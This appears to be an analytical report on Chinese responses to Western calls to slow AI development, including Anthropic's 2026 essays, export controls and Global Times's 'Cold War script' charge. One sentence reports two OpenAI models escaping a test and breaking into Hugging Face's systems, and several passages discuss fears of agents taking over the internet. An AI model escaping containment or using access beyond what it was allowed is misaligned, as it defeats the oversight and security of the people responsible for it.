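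Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, doesn't mention the Statement in issue 23 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, which covers late September to early November 2025. The omission is very weak evidence that the Statement drew little attention in China. The newsletter contains selected items, mostly on Chinese policy and research, and its editors could easily have left out an American petition even if people in China were discussing it widely.

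The same issue also reports on an interview about technological competition with Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. She accused the United States of treating China's rise as a "tech war" and compared this to its earlier efforts to contain the Soviet Union and Japan. She also warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI that learns by itself. Li evidently saw no contradiction between these views, and her complaint was about American government strategy, not appeals for caution.

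Academic interest in the Statement came later and was brief. In their July 2026 report from Fudan University, Yang and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an example of scientists warning about AI, in the same sentence as the pause letter and China's own governance initiative. They agree that superintelligence is becoming a real problem, but they don't take up the idea of a ban. They propose an ethical "contract" between people and intelligent machines, which would require a system to suspend any action that caused a moral conflict until humans had discussed it. They are also suspicious of the power of multinational technology companies.

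Foreign journalists gave the Chinese signatures different amounts of attention. Asia Business Daily found it notable that Yao and Zhang had signed while competition between China and the United States was intensifying. In Asia Times, Jan Krikke described the signatories as "mostly Western" and named no Chinese ones. He contrasted a Western moral fear of unregulated ambition with a Chinese confidence that society can steer technology, which he traced to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought. He is right that the Chinese government emphasises putting AI to use, but his contrast oversimplifies Chinese opinion. Yao had warned of existential risks four months earlier, and Krikke quoted nobody in China who had commented on the Statement.

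No Chinese commentator is known to have accused FLI, in the months after the Statement's release, of using it to contain China. Such accusations may exist on social media, and they appeared in 2026 in response to other calls for a slowdown. But one study suggests they would have been unusual in the Chinese technology press. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, none of them FLI's Statement, and found that 85% took no position on the essays' content.

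Some of that neutrality came from editing. All four essays dealt with competition between the United States and China, yet only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thought contributors and editors had probably made such cuts without instructions from the state. Readers of these versions had less reason to distrust Western warnings about AI, because they did not see how openly some of the people issuing them wanted China to lose the competition.

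## The charge that slowing AI down is meant to contain China

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and the American government to slow China down. The containment charge appeared in the Chinese press the next day, though it is hard to find in Chinese reactions to the two FLI texts.

### How the American appeals became tied to export controls

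Anthropic had already called for a slowdown on 4 June. Its researchers warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that within two years AI might design and train its own successors, a process they called recursive self-improvement. They wanted leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, if each could verify what the others were doing.

Analysts at Fudan University, in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), suspected a commercial motive for the call. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days earlier, after investors valued it at $965 billion, and it released two new models five days later. The analysts noted that the figures Anthropic used to warn about fast progress also advertised its technical lead to investors. They also doubted that anyone could verify a pause, because training in a private data centre is easier to hide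 than a missile silo.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July, was milder. It came soon after two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Since the statement restricted nobody, it gave Chinese readers little reason to suspect containment.

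In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to begin slowing AI training down, though not to stop it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought the pause FLI wanted in 2023 had "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI.

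He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, stop the theft of American models, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Amodei stated this aim openly, but his critics disputed whether he also meant what he wrote about safety.

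### The official reply and the newspaper's

The Foreign Ministry's reply was fairly restrained. Asked about the essay on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). He neither denied that AI was dangerous nor said that Amodei was using safety as a pretext. A top Chinese security official had come closer to making that accusation the day before, in an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

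Global Times made the charge in full in a commentary of 13 September by an unnamed writer, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). It described Amodei's plan as cutting off China's supplies to widen America's lead, and only then negotiating a joint slowdown. The writer thought the plan's real purpose was to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. "Tech right" was an odd label for Amodei, since that same week President Trump was denouncing calls for a slowdown.

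The writer nevertheless accepted that fast progress could lead to a loss of control, and argued that excluding China would make this more likely. China is one of the largest suppliers of open AI models, so controlling the pace without it would be meaningless. This is a good argument against a slowdown among democracies alone. Amodei would accept part of it, because he also thought pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

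Several papers and websites attributed the phrase "Cold War script" to different people. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed it to "Beijing" in the headline and reported that the Commerce Ministry had called the essay proof of American technological hegemony. But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes the same Global Times report that Stan used, and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) both say the ministry was responding to American accusations of distillation. Stan probably mistook that response for a reply to Amodei.

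The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a Global Times editorial, not from a ministry, though the paper is state-backed and its editorials often resemble official thinking. Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese commentary on 13 September and credited it to Global Times. Reuters also attributed the words to a Global Times editorial, in a story carried by The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026), and translated the Chinese word for "script" as "playbook". *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published by the Western technology site The Decoder, had already made the comparison about an earlier Amodei essay, but nothing indicates that Global Times borrowed it.

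### The experts in Global Times

Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, told Global Times for its report of 14 September that Amodei's rhetoric was "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". He said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that cheap Chinese open models were threatening Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it.

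Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, said an AI company gains from frightening people because a government that believes AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation treats the company as "strategic infrastructure". Liu said this makes the company more valuable and keeps competitors out, but that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

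Xin Qiang of Fudan University was more worried about international rules. He told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. This is a more careful form of the containment charge, because rules can lock in those advantages even if their drafters were sincere.

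Two days later Global Times widened the charge to include Americans who opposed a slowdown. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) interviewed experts who thought both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a company struggling to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought AI companies were making excuses for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed an American habit of assuming that any country that gets ahead will push the others down.

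The experts' charge had some basis, since both Amodei and the politicians who rejected his plan wanted the United States to stay ahead. But if asking for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, the charge is about American rivalry with China, and we can learn little from it about slowdowns.

Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". In essays published on 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said their companies had slowed down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Six weeks isn't long, and the evidence comes from the companies themselves, but the reported slowdown counts against Ma's prediction.

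### Why the suspicion was easy to believe

By September, Chinese readers had seen the American government restrict their country's AI industry for months, citing security each time. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American warning about AI safety can sound like the official reason for a sanction.

In a July column in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), Hu Dingkun (2026) accused the United States of using safety to create a technology gap. His main example was from 12 June, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreigners from using them. In August, *美国筑起AI墙* ("America builds an AI wall"), by the state broadcaster CCTV (2026), listed further restrictions on Chinese companies, universities, humanoid robots and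 power inverters. The Pentagon had put one robot maker, Unitree, on a list a week after the company announced a joint design with the American chip company Nvidia.

The pressure was highest in the week of Amodei's essay. On 9 September, Hu Xijin (2026), a nationalist commentator and former editor of Global Times, wrote in *美方是真急了* ("The Americans are really worried") that three American security agencies had just accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation. A CIA deputy director had also described private Chinese technology companies as legitimate targets for espionage. Hu also reported that an American think tank wanted Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres if China was about to build human-level AI first, although he acknowledged that this was not government policy. A reader of Hu's article on Wednesday was unlikely to see Amodei as a neutral expert on safety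 when reading his essay on Saturday.

Anthropic's own record made this worse. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies must lead in AI and should "decide not to make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This was probably the policy paper of 14 May that Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised for advising Washington to slow China's AI development. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still combined coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

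### The Hong Kong forum

Senior Chinese advisers answered the November essays at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. According to Faisal, he opposed hindering AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals.

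Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) repeats these remarks from a South China Morning Post report, and none of them includes an accusation that anyone is containing China. Gao and Gong opposed a general slowdown mainly because they valued development, much as Chinese executives had in 2023.

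Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals also brings him closer to Amodei than his slogan suggests. Amodei had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which people fear partly because it could produce such systems. But Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems, because nobody will have identified them in time.

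Neither Gao nor Gong is known to have signed either FLI text, and Xue's signature on the 2025 statement is unconfirmed, so the forum is not evidence that Chinese signatories had changed their minds.

### People who worry about both AI and American policy

Xiao Qian criticised Amodei sharply in Global Times, but had argued for cooperation on AI safety ten days earlier. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) complained that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls. Xiao recommended that neither government impose new restrictions just before a dialogue, and criticised Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from the talks. Xiao's examples of useful cooperation included emergency contacts for AI accidents and joint work against cyberattacks by criminals. In 2025, Li Yan, the think tank researcher,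 had likewise worried about both AI and American policy.

The Chinese government also shared some of Amodei's fears. In the week after his essay, it published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in the article, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and Beijing. But Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

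Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had avoided much of this charge in April, at the fifth IDAIS meeting in London. They and their Western colleagues warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University reports that they asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve how they evaluate them. They also mentioned losing control of autonomous AI as a later danger. The containment charge hardly applies to these measures, because neither country would have to give up its position in the race to adopt them. But safeguards against hackers and terrorists would not slow a race towards superintelligence.

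### Who gains from each kind of limit

Many Americans thought Amodei's plan would help China. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and a British website published a critique by Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Indian and American commentators had criticized the pause letter on similar grounds in 2023. The American and Chinese critics focused on different halves of Amodei's plan. An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see what each half does.

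Suppose the leading country's best AI scores 100 points and the follower's scores 80. Each gains 20 points a year, so the follower is one year behind. The table shows their scores a year later.

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Nobody may go above 100 for six months | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Everyone stops for six months, wherever they are | 110 | 90 | 20 |
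| Chip controls halve the follower's speed | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Nobody may go above 200 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| The leader halves its speed and keeps the chip controls | 110 | 90 | 20 |

The pause letter resembles the limit at 100, with GPT-4 at 100. If Chinese companies were two years behind, as Zhou Hongyi said, a six-month pause would have cut the American lead to about eighteen months. FLI was right that six months was too short for China to catch up, but the pause would still have helped China a little, so it would have been a very poor way to contain China.

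A six-month pause would matter much more now than in 2023, which makes the American worry about one stronger. Hu Xijin, citing American media, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only a few months, and Qi cited a 2026 Stanford University report in which the difference in overall performance was 2.7%. A difference in test scores can't be converted into months, but if Hu's estimate is right, six months might be enough for China to draw level.

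The Statement on Superintelligence resembles the limit at 200, which has no effect in the first year. The leader reaches the limit after five years and has to stop, and the follower gets there a year later. So a ban that everyone obeyed would eventually erase the leader's advantage. But if chip controls stayed in place, the follower would be at only 130 when the leader stopped and would need seven more years to catch up. The controls would cause that delay, and FLI did not ask for them in either text.

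Amodei's proposal resembles the last row. Slowing down reduces the leader's advantage, and chip controls restore it. With these numbers the gap stays at 20 points, but the follower needs two years to cover it instead of one. Amodei expected the American lead to grow, which would happen if the controls slowed China more than American companies slowed themselves. The containment charge is therefore correct about one effect of his plan and one of his stated aims. It is less convincing about the slowdown itself, which on its own would help China.

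The example leaves out how much countries learn from each other. If Chinese companies advance partly by studying or distilling American models, a pause in America would slow them too. With recursive self-improvement, however, the country with the best AI could use it to pull further ahead, so a speed limit would protect the follower.

It also doesn't establish anyone's motives. Someone might propose a pause to hold China back and be wrong about the pause's effect. Amodei might favour chip controls because he believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous or because they protect Anthropic's market, and the gap would widen equally in either case. His readiness to delay his own model is some evidence that he believes the warnings, though a short delay could also be good publicity.

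A pause that looks neutral could still be unfair to China. If American companies kept buying chips during the pause while export controls limited Chinese purchases, the Americans would restart much faster. One-sided verification would be worse. The Fudan analysts noted that eight American technology companies had agreed to put their AI on classified military networks, where outsiders can't easily see what it does. If both countries agreed to stop for six months and only the follower did, the scores after a year would be 120 and 90, the same as under the chip controls. China would have good reason to refuse a pause that its inspectors could not check, even if the Americans proposing it were sincere.
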